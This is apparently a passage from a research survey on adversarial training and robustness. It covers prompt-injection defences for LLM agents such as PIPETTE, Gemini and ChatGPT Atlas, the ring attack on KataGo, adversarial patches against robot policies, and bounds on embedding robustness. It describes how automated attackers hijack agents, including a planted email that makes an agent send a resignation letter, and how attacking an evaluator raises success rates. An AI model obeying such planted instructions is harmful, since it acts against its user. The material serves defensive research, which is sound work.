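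This training needs many planted texts. Developers can produce them with an automated attacker, a second language model that gets a reward whenever its text hijacks the agent. He and colleagues found that the attacker that succeeds most often doesn't always provide the best training data.

He and colleagues ran two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 training tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attack texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the agent on each set of texts and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. The strongest of these attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's texts on 19 tasks, but the copy trained on RL-Hammer's texts on only 11.

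They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised training, which teaches the agent to copy its actions from runs without an attack. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the strongest of the three attacks succeeded. The last column is for the attacker that He and colleagues designed.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's texts | PISmith's texts | PIPETTE's texts |
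|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's texts gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. These results show that training against a more successful attacker doesn't guarantee a more robust agent, but there are too few of them to show that it usually produces a weaker one.

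Supervised training looks better than reinforcement learning in this table, but it often made the agents less useful. On RL-Hammer's texts, it cut clean completion for Llama 3.1 8B from 40.21% to 15.46%, while reinforcement learning cut it to 29.90%. Some of supervised training's apparent robustness may come from the agents doing less overall.

### Many wordings of a few strategies

He and colleagues think that the attackers kept rewording a few successful strategies. Once an attacker finds a strategy that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep collecting rewards by reusing that strategy across tasks. Training an agent on thousands of such texts may fix only one weakness. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy these measures by changing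 capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure variety of strategy, He and colleagues have a language model explain how each successful text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turn the explanations into embeddings, which form the columns of a matrix X, and look for a small set of basic strategies D that minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The matrix Γ records how much each basic strategy contributes to each explanation. The first term is small if the strategies reproduce the explanations well, and the second favours using few strategies for each explanation. PIPETTE uses 32 basic strategies. For a new text, the program finds the strategies that match it best, and another language model scores how completely they explain the text, from 0 to 1.

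He et al. checked how well each attacker's strategies explained the texts of a separate attack. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's score stopped rising early and sometimes fell, even as PISmith collected more texts. These results support their explanation, although nobody has compared the grader's scores with human judgements.

PIPETTE's own attacker gets an extra reward for finding a new strategy:

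H × (1 − e),

where H is 1 if the text hijacks the agent and 0 otherwise, and e is the grader's score. A successful text that known strategies explain completely earns nothing extra, while one with a score of 0.4 earns 0.6. Meaningless text may also be hard to explain, but it earns nothing unless it works. The program updates the set of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't go on collecting the reward for the same discovery.

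With this reward, the score on the separate attack rose to about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama 3.1 8B. Training on PIPETTE's texts also produced the most robust agent in all four settings. But its attacker broke more training tasks than the others and produced the largest collection on both models, so variety may not be the only reason, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The results still support the advice in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* to ask how many distinct techniques a developer has tested, since a count of successful attacks may include many copies.

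### Telling the agent which words were wrong

A single reward for a whole run gives the agent little guidance. An agent that ignores the planted instruction but stops before finishing the user's task gets 0, the same reward as one that obeys the attacker, even though the two mistakes need different corrections. PIPETTE adds two kinds of feedback.

Before each action, the agent must reason about whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect it and whether every planned tool call serves the user's goal. Outside data may supply details for that goal, such as the new rent, but may not add another goal. A language model checks this reasoning and rewards the agent if it was done properly.

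The other addition gives feedback on individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is planted, so the program can add a hint that tells the agent either to ignore that text or to follow it. For each token y that the agent wrote without a hint, the program computes

log[p(y | safe hint) / p(y | unsafe hint)].

Suppose the agent writes the name of a tool for sending money. If that token has a probability of 1% with the safe hint and 50% with the unsafe one, its value is log(0.01/0.50) = −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. A token that continues the user's task tends to get a positive value. The two hints have the same format, so comparing them should largely cancel out the effect of adding a hint. The program limits the values and gives them a small weight, so the outcome of the run still counts most.

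He and colleagues tested these additions one at a time on Qwen3-4B, using an attack that imitates the format of a chat.

| Training | Attack success | Completion under attack | Clean completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With reasoning | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With reasoning and token feedback | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

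The simple outcome reward provided most of the protection. Reasoning mainly helped the agent finish its work under attack. Token feedback may have improved completion of clean tasks, but the rise from 61.86% to 64.95% is a difference of three tasks out of 97.

### How the trained agents held up

Five prewritten attacks in AgentDojo almost never worked on the fully trained agents, succeeding on average 0.48% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 0.43% against Llama 3.1 8B. A harder test on the same 40 tasks as before let the attacker try about 250 texts per task and learn from the agent's responses. The genetic search in the table keeps a varied collection of planted texts and repeatedly alters them.

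| Model | Defence | TAP succeeds | Genetic search succeeds | Clean completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% | 92.78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own training | 50% | 92.5% | 50.52% |
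| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE as well | 5% | 10% | 49.48% |

SecOPD, another recent method, trains an agent to act on attacked data the same way a second model acts on that data without the planted text. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to prioritize instructions from developers and users over text from tools, but the genetic search still hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks. PIPETTE reduced that number to four.

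Llama 3.1 8B looks fairly safe even without a defence, probably because it is a weak agent. A model that finishes only 40% of its user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too. Differences between models are therefore weak evidence of how well the defences work, and comparing the rows for one model is better.

These are good results, but the attackers were limited. They used a language model with only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues expect that attackers with a larger budget might succeed more often. The attackers learned from the agent's behaviour, but their instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, so the attacks weren't adaptive in the stricter sense of being designed for one defence. An attacker who knew about the agent's two reasoning checks could try to defeat them directly.

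The rates are also imprecise because they come from only 40 tasks. They could be lower on ordinary tasks, since He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B. The training tasks came from a different benchmark, AgentDyn, but AgentDyn shares some tools with AgentDojo, and some of the planted tasks in both have similar aims, such as transferring money to the attacker.

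PIPETTE also collects attacks only once, from the original agent. Adversarial training on images computes new attacks as the weights change, which can reveal weaknesses that the training creates. He et al. leave repeated rounds of attack and training to future work, and note that the attacker might succeed too rarely against a trained agent to learn anything.

### What Google and OpenAI report

The large developers also train their agents on automated attacks. Shi and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, describe how they did it for Gemini 2.5:

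1. They generated many conversations in which Gemini used tools and had access to invented private data.
2. They ran several automated attacks to find thousands of planted texts that made the model send this data to an attacker.
3. They produced a safe response to each attack by adding a warning to the model's input, and kept only responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the planted one.
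4. They fine-tuned the model on these responses and also used reinforcement learning.

They then computed new attacks on Gemini 2.5. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often the attacks obtained a passport number.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
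| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Beam search, which builds strings of random-looking tokens, almost stopped working. The other two attacks, which use ordinary language, remained much more effective. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly explains this, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. The tests used the same attack methods as the training, so they don't show how well the model resists new ones.

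Shi and colleagues measured the fall from 92% to 18% on 1,799 prompts whose planted texts had been optimised against Gemini 2.0. They say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only this test.

A simple warning worked better than adversarial training against TAP, the strongest attack. When Shi and colleagues followed the outside data with an instruction not to reveal private information, TAP succeeded on the calendar task 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, compared with 94.6% against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 without the warning. Combining the warning with adversarial training reduced the rate to 6.2%. But the warning could also stop the agent from sharing data when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues think it may work less well against more complicated attacks. Even 6.2% is a lot if an attacker can reuse one text, because the attack would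 succeed against about 62 of every thousand similar users. Creating an effective text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't have to make a model less capable. Their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. This makes a severe loss unlikely, but the leaderboard doesn't compare the same model with and without the training or measure how well an agent completes tasks. They regard the training as one layer of protection alongside safeguards outside the model, which these tests didn't include.

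OpenAI repeatedly trains the agent in its Atlas browser to resist planted instructions, according to the company's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). An automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a text to plant and runs a simulation of the agent's response. The attacker can read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't, and revise the text several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent, concentrating on attacks that still work.

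In one attack found this way, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that human testers had missed, and that it can cause harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps. Google's tests covered only attacks that needed one extra tool call.

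Repeating the search against each new version is closer to adversarial training on images than PIPETTE's single round is. But OpenAI's account gives no success rates from before or after training, so outsiders can't use it to judge how much the cycle helps. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need for a task, check the confirmation requests that appear before actions such as purchases, and give narrow instructions.

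## Does adversarial training work for systems that act, such as game players and robots?

Adversarial training protects game players and robots mainly against the kinds of attackers they trained against. One version of KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, went through nine rounds of training against programs built to beat it, and a newly trained attacker still won 81% of its games against it. The evidence for robots is thinner. In one simulated test, switching to a network retrained on attacked camera images raised a robot arm's success rate from 8% to 49% when the switch came 0.4 seconds after the attack took effect, but only to 22% when it came after two seconds.

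### What an action changes

A robot's action changes the next image it receives, so errors can build up. For example, if an altered image makes an arm move too far left, the arm may reach a position that was rare in the policy's training data, and the policy may then make another error even if nobody alters the next image.

In a game, an attacker can also be the other player, instead of altering the system's input directly. This requires no access to the camera or the screen, and there is no budget ε because the game's rules already limit the attacker's moves.

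Adversarial training should be easier in some ways for game-playing programs, because the developer doesn't have to guess the perturbation set and the final score shows who won. Many of these programs also learn by playing against themselves, so in every training game they face an opponent that plays to win.

### Altering what a player sees

Deep reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used FGSM against networks that had learned four Atari games this way. A frame of Pong has no correct label, so they used the action the network rated highest as the label and changed the pixels to make that action less likely. Changes that people could hardly see cut the networks' game scores sharply. Changes computed on one network often lowered another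 network's scores too, even when the other was trained with a different algorithm.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally defined the problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step the world is in a state s, but the attacker shows the policy a different state ŝ from a permitted set. The policy chooses an action based on ŝ, and the action takes effect in s. Finding the most damaging attacker for a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the reward reversed. Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no single policy that is best in every state, and that a policy that acts partly at random can do better than any policy that doesn't.

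They also proved a limit on the damage. Let V(s) be the total reward a policy expects from state s, and let D be the total variation distance between two lists of action probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Then the largest loss an attacker can cause is at most

α · max_s max_ŝ D(π(s), π(ŝ)), where α = 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R_max.

R_max is the largest reward or penalty for one step, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward counts γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier. So if the policy's choices hardly change when its observations change, an attacker can't do much harm.

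The limit is very loose, though. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, total reward lies between −100 and 100, and α is about 19,800. The limit on lost reward is then 20 at a distance of 0.001 and 198, nearly the whole range, at a distance of 0.01. The theorem is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues penalise the largest change in the policy's output that a permitted change in the observation can cause, much as TRADES does for classifiers.

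In Pong, a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most one brightness level made an ordinary network lose 0–21 instead of winning 21–0. A network trained with a version of the penalty won 21–0 with or without the attack. But PGD targets only the next action. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning to train attackers that plan for a whole run. On simulated walking robots, these attackers did more damage than earlier attacks, including to policies trained with the penalty.

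### Pushes and opponents

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walking and balancing robots against an adversary that pushed them. If a is the robot's action, b the force the adversary applies and r the robot's reward, training looks for

max_μ min_ν E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)],

where μ is the robot's policy and ν is the adversary's. The program trains one of them for a while with the other held fixed, then swaps. The resulting policies coped better than ordinary ones when testers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor. This is evidence of robustness to unfamiliar conditions, which is what the method was for, but not of robustness to a new adversary.

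In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained new opponents to beat existing players in simulated games. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. The runner and the original blocker had both learned by playing against other trained players. They froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% as many steps as the runner's own training. The new blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the original. It never stood up, and won by moving its limbs on the ground in ways that made the runner fall over.

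When Gleave and colleagues hid the new blocker's position from the runner, the blocker's win rate fell to 1%. It had therefore been winning by taking body positions that were in effect adversarial examples for the runner, rather than by getting in its way.

Training the runner against this blocker protected it only from that one. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new blocker that defeated it by tripping it.

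### The attack on KataGo

Simulated runners fall over easily, which might explain that failure. KataGo is a much harder test because it learned Go by playing a huge number of games against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it didn't use the network's gradients. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

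The attacker doesn't play Go well. It lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never played. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned the attack and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer.

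Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had already introduced the first by adding hand-made positions with ring-shaped groups to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points first, so it might misjudge a large ring.

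| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The differences between these rates mean little, because the rates also depend on how long each program searches before it moves. Some of the defences worked against known attackers, but none withstood a new one. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring attack. KataGo had learned to recognise particular rings, but not how to tell in general when a ring is in danger. Agents trained on thousands of planted instructions had a similar problem, because many of the instructions were rewordings of a few strategies.

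The result is discouraging because Go is a favourable case for defence. The perturbation set is exactly defined, training games are easy to generate compared with a robot's movements, and the program has far more skill than it needs to refute the attack. However, the attackers could play as many games as they liked against a program that didn't change, and they could run its network. An opponent who meets a program for the first time has neither advantage, although anyone can copy an attack once it is public.

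### Misleading a robot's camera

Attacks on vision-language-action models mostly use patches or other objects in the camera's view. Many of the tests below use LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a single patch that disrupts several robot policies. They optimised it on FastWAM, a world action model, which predicts both how the scene will change and what to do. The optimisation maximises the change in the internal features that FastWAM uses to compute movements. They then placed the patch, a 25-centimetre square, under an object in the simulator and tested it on four other policies without further optimisation. The table gives average success over the four groups of tasks for one of two versions of the patch.

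| Policy | No patch | Patch with random colours | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 50.00% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 26.00% |

LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are also world action models, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are vision-language-action models, so the patch worked across quite different designs. The random patch, which served as a control, lowered FastWAM's score by 33 points, so part of the damage comes from having any strange square on the table.

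The attacker can also move the patch to choose which object the robot mishandles. When Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object in two-object tasks, the robots completed only 7 of 300 runs. In 90% of the failures, the robot still handled the first object correctly. The patch did much less harm when it was put in fixed places on the table away from the objects.

An attacker may see only the beginning of a robot's task before having to act. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a patch from the first 10 to 40 camera frames and left it in place for the rest of the run. They designed it to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to make the arm's path more curved. When the patch was computed from 30 frames, OpenVLA failed in 81% of simulated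 runs on average, and compressing or blurring the images hardly helped.

That 81% includes runs that would have failed anyway. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports that OpenVLA completed only 53% to 78% of unattacked runs, depending on the group. A trial on a real arm is easier to interpret. A printed patch reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 runs in each condition.

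Other attacks use a solid object. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, optimised the surface pattern of a ball with a three-centimetre radius. The search needed only the robot's behaviour with slightly different patterns, not gradients, but it took about a week on one data-centre GPU. The table shows average success without and with the ball for two models that control a pair of arms. The simulated averages are calculated from the individual results for 13 tasks, and the real-robot averages cover five tasks.

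| Model | Simulated, clear table | Simulated, clutter and changing light | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | 59.5% → 27.2% | 33.2% → 2.0% | 43.2% → 17.6% |
| π0 | 76.7% → 36.8% | 35.7% → 1.8% | 60.2% → 28.4% |

Yang and colleagues compared the patterned ball with no ball. Since even a patch with random colours can do considerable harm, an ordinary ball might cause some of this loss.

### Making the robot do something else

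All these attacks make the robot fail. Making it complete a task chosen by the attacker is harder because its actions and observations affect each other. Earlier attacks recorded the robot doing the attacker's task, then searched for an image change that would make the model repeat the recorded movements when given the user's instruction. But if the arm deviates slightly, it ends up somewhere the recording doesn't cover, and the recorded movements are then wrong.

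Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, instead run the robot repeatedly with the current image change applied. For the positions the robot reaches, they compute the movements the model would make if given the attacker's instruction, and use those as the new target. They focus on the point where progress towards the attacker's task stops, but continue to train on the steps before it.

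They tested five models in LIBERO on layouts not used to build the attack. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255, the robot completed the attacker's task in 75.9% of runs, compared with 43.2% for the older method. With patches, the gain was small, from 46.2% to 50.6%. When a user told a real robot arm to pick up a toy bee, a printed patch made it pick up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for the older method.

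These attacks need the model's weights, and they can fail when the instruction or the model changes slightly. On one model, rewording the user's instruction cut the attack's success rate from 72.8% to 19.6%. Patches made for that model worked at most 12% of the time on a close variant of it.

### Damage that outlasts the attack

Removing a patch doesn't put the robot back where it would have been. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how much this matters for OpenVLA-OFT in simulation. With a patch in view throughout, success fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO's long tasks and from 94% to 20% on its goal tasks. They then showed the patch for only a limited time and let the same policy continue with the remaining steps after removing it.

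A robot might recover badly simply because its errors were large, whatever caused them. Wu and colleagues therefore added errors of the same size as those the patch caused, either in a new random direction each time or always in the same random direction. The table shows how often the robot still finished its task two seconds after the patch began to affect its movements.

| What happened before | Long tasks | Goal tasks |
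|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Errors of the same size, one fixed direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Errors of the same size, changing directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Patch with random content | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |

So the optimised patch leads the arm into positions that are unusually hard to recover from, and the size of the errors doesn't explain why. No object left the workspace and every failed run timed out, so the robot might have recovered more often with more time.

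The older OpenVLA did worse. After two seconds of the optimised patch, only 3% of runs were recoverable, compared with 42% after a random patch. Both models have the same underlying network, and all the tests used one kind of patch, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or patches.

*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on world models, also examines recovery. A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action, and an agent can use it to plan or to practise on simulated experience. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark test in which the attack covers only half of a run, so that testers can see how well the agent recovers afterwards. Such agents often carry a summary of past observations from step to step, so false observations might affect their plans after the attack has ended. The ability to predict the scene did not protect the world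 action models in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### Training the robot on attacked images

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* applies an idea much like FARE's to robots.

This 2025 paper describes how to fine-tune only the image encoder so that its embeddings of both patched and clean images stay close to the original encoder's embeddings of the clean images. The rest of the robot's network can then stay unchanged. FARE's permitted changes include leaving the image as it is, but a patch always covers part of the image, so the developer has to add clean images to the training explicitly.

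Wu and colleagues tested a broader form of adversarial fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole backbone of OpenVLA-OFT through small added weight matrices. One version pasted three optimised patches onto ordinary training images. Another trained on images from positions the robot had reached under attack, paired with the movements the original policy would have chosen there without the patch. In the test, the original policy ran until 0.4 or two seconds after the patch took effect, and the retrained policy then took over with the patch still in view.

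| Training | Long, after 0.4 s | Long, after 2 s | Long, no attack | Goal, after 0.4 s | Goal, after 2 s | Goal, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 93.3% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 96.7% |
| Ordinary image distortions | 7.7% | 7.7% | 91.1% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 98.9% |
| Patches on ordinary images | 48.7% | 21.8% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| Positions reached under attack | 47.4% | 20.5% | 93.3% | 88.1% | 39.3% | 98.9% |

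Training on patches clearly helped, while training on ordinary distortions did not. Clean performance hardly changed, although 30 clean runs per test are too few to detect a small loss. Training on images from positions the robot reached under attack worked no better than training on ordinary images with patches added, so developers don't have to run the robot under attack to collect training images.

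The test patches were new, but Wu and colleagues made them with the same method as the training patches. They did not compute patches against the retrained policy, so this was not an adaptive test. The training also used three fixed patches and did not search for new ones as the weights changed.

A full search would be slow for robots. Ye and colleagues needed about 89 minutes on a data-centre GPU to build one attack on one task, including about 50 simulated runs. At that rate, building a new attack for each of 10,000 weight updates would take about 20 months. The patches that Wang, Han and colleagues computed from the start of a run took about 50 seconds each, so 10,000 would take about six days. But a policy trained against the faster attack might not withstand the slower one, just as classifiers trained with FGSM often fail against PGD.

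### Checking the camera against the joints

A robot has information that an image classifier lacks. Sensors in its joints measure where the arm is, and a patch can't change their readings. Wang, Xu and Li use this to detect attacks without any adversarial training:

1. From the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's position, the program works out which parts of the image should show the robot.
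2. It compares the encoder's features for each part of the image with typical features of the robot and of the background. This gives each part a weight wₖ for how much it looks like the robot to the encoder, and the weights add up to 1.
3. It computes √(Σ wₖdₖ²), where dₖ is the distance from part k to the nearest place where the robot should be.
4. If the result is too high, the program hides the parts of the image that contribute most to it, a few at a time, until it falls below the threshold or reaches a limit.

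Suppose 90% of the weight lies where the robot should be and a patch pulls the other 10% to a point eight units away. The score is √(0.1 × 8²), or about 2.5, while a perfect match would score 0.

Wang, Xu and Li tested this defence on eight attacks against OpenVLA and four against π0. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, the attacks cut OpenVLA's success rate to 0–6%, and the defence raised it to 58–69%, compared with 78% without an attack. When there was no attack, the defence changed success rates by at most three points in either direction, which is within the normal variation for 100 runs. On a real arm, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the arm completed 16 of them.

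Unlike the fine-tuned policies, this defence has been tested against two adaptive attacks. In one, the patch had to leave the robot's visual features nearly unchanged. In the other, the attacker knew the detector and optimised the patch to keep the detector's score low. Patches that met either requirement well did little more damage than random noise. This is encouraging, but both attacks were versions of a single older one, and they were tested only on OpenVLA and one group of tasks.

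An attacker could also disrupt the model's perception of the objects without changing how the robot appears. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that their method can't stop this, but they expect such attacks to need detailed knowledge of the task and so to transfer poorly. Liu and colleagues' patch casts some doubt on this, because it disrupts the model's perception of whichever object is on top of it and works on policies it was not made for. The test did not include this patch, which may also disrupt the model's perception of the robot, in which case the detector would catch it.

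Another defence, SARF, fine-tunes the image encoder to correct the attention that a patch has disrupted, so it depends on the attacks used in training. CertVLA hides different parts of the image in turn and checks whether the resulting actions agree. This can prove robustness, but the robot has to run its model several times for each decision.

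## Does a robust component make the whole decision-making system robust?

A robust component does not by itself make the whole system robust. The rest of the system can amplify any disturbance that gets through, and an attacker may be able to attack another part. In one test of web-browsing agents, adding an evaluator to review the agent's work cut the attack success rate from 31% to 25%. When the attacker also targeted the evaluator, the rate rose to 36%, higher than with no evaluator.

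### From embedding to decision

Suppose an encoder f turns a camera image into an embedding, and a decision network h turns the embedding into a score. A vehicle brakes if the score is positive. Let η be the furthest that any permitted change to the image can move the embedding:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ η.

The Lipschitz constant L of the decision network is the smallest number for which

|h(z) − h(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖

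holds for every pair of embeddings z and z′. It measures how steeply the score can change. Together, the two inequalities show that an attack on the image can change the score by at most Lη.

With η = 0.2 and L = 3, the score can move by up to 0.6. If it is 0.5 on the clean image, an attack might push it to −0.1 and stop the vehicle from braking, so the bound doesn't protect this decision. It would protect one with a score of 0.7. (An unprotected decision may still survive, because the change that moves the embedding furthest may not be the one that lowers the score most.)

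A developer can reduce η by hardening the encoder, or reduce L by making the decision network less sensitive. But a network that must tell situations apart can't be arbitrarily insensitive. Suppose two situations that call for opposite actions have embeddings a distance D apart and scores of m and −m. The score changes by 2m over that distance, so L is at least 2m/D. The bound guarantees protection only if m is greater than Lη, which is possible only if D is greater than 2η. With η = 0.2, the encoder must place the two embeddings more than 0.4 apart, or the bound can't guarantee protection for any decision network.

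Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a version of this for a linear decision layer that chooses among several classes. The choice of class y is safe if the embedding moves by no more than

min_{j≠y} (s_y − s_j)/‖w_y − w_j‖,

where s_j is the score of class j and w_j is its list of weights. They took encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained, added new linear layers for other image collections, and attacked the results. Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, but many robust images didn't meet it. With an encoder hardened on CIFAR-100, the new CIFAR-10 classifier had 42.2% robust accuracy, while only 13.4% of images met the condition.

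These theorems don't cover decision networks with several nonlinear layers, such as most robot policies. For those, a developer can bound the network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers, but the bound is often far too high. For example, three layers with constants of 2 give an upper bound of 8, even if the network's output never changes that steeply.

### How far can an attack move the embedding?

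Nobody can compute η exactly for a large encoder. Developers usually attack the encoder and record the largest shift they find, which is only a lower limit on η. This estimate depends heavily on the attack. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) attacked a CLIP encoder protected by a denoiser, with an ℓ2 budget of 8. Under PGD, 79.8% of the attacked embeddings kept a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the clean ones, compared with only 5.4% under the stronger APGD. A developer who ran only PGD would have put a much lower estimate of η into the bound.

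The shift also depends on the kind of image. Nern and colleagues measured it for an encoder hardened on ImageNet and compared classifiers built on it:

| Images | Average embedding shift under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (scenery) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

On ImageNet itself, the average shift was 1.27. The encoder worked well on unaltered pictures of clothing, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that it had lost all its robustness on them. Measuring the shift requires no labels, so a developer can check it on images from the intended application before building anything else.

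If the developer retrains the encoder, the earlier measurement of its robustness no longer applies. Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the whole CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10 without any attacks. Clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. The ImageNet encoder had little robustness on CIFAR-10 when frozen, and fine-tuning it raised robust accuracy from 16% to 38%. Freezing the encoder is therefore safer only when its robustness carries over to the new images.

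It is possible to prove a limit on the shift by adapting randomised smoothing. Xia and colleagues average the embeddings of many noisy copies of an image. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies' embeddings and the clean one, and let S = (1 + c)/2. After an attack of ℓ2 size r, the similarity between the averaged embedding and the clean one is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1,

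where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is again the share of a bell curve below z. The method used 10,000 noisy copies per image. With a denoiser in front of CLIP and a small correcting network behind it, it guaranteed a similarity of at least 0.5 up to an average radius of 0.455. For an attacker who changes a whole image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 0.3 of a brightness level per colour value.

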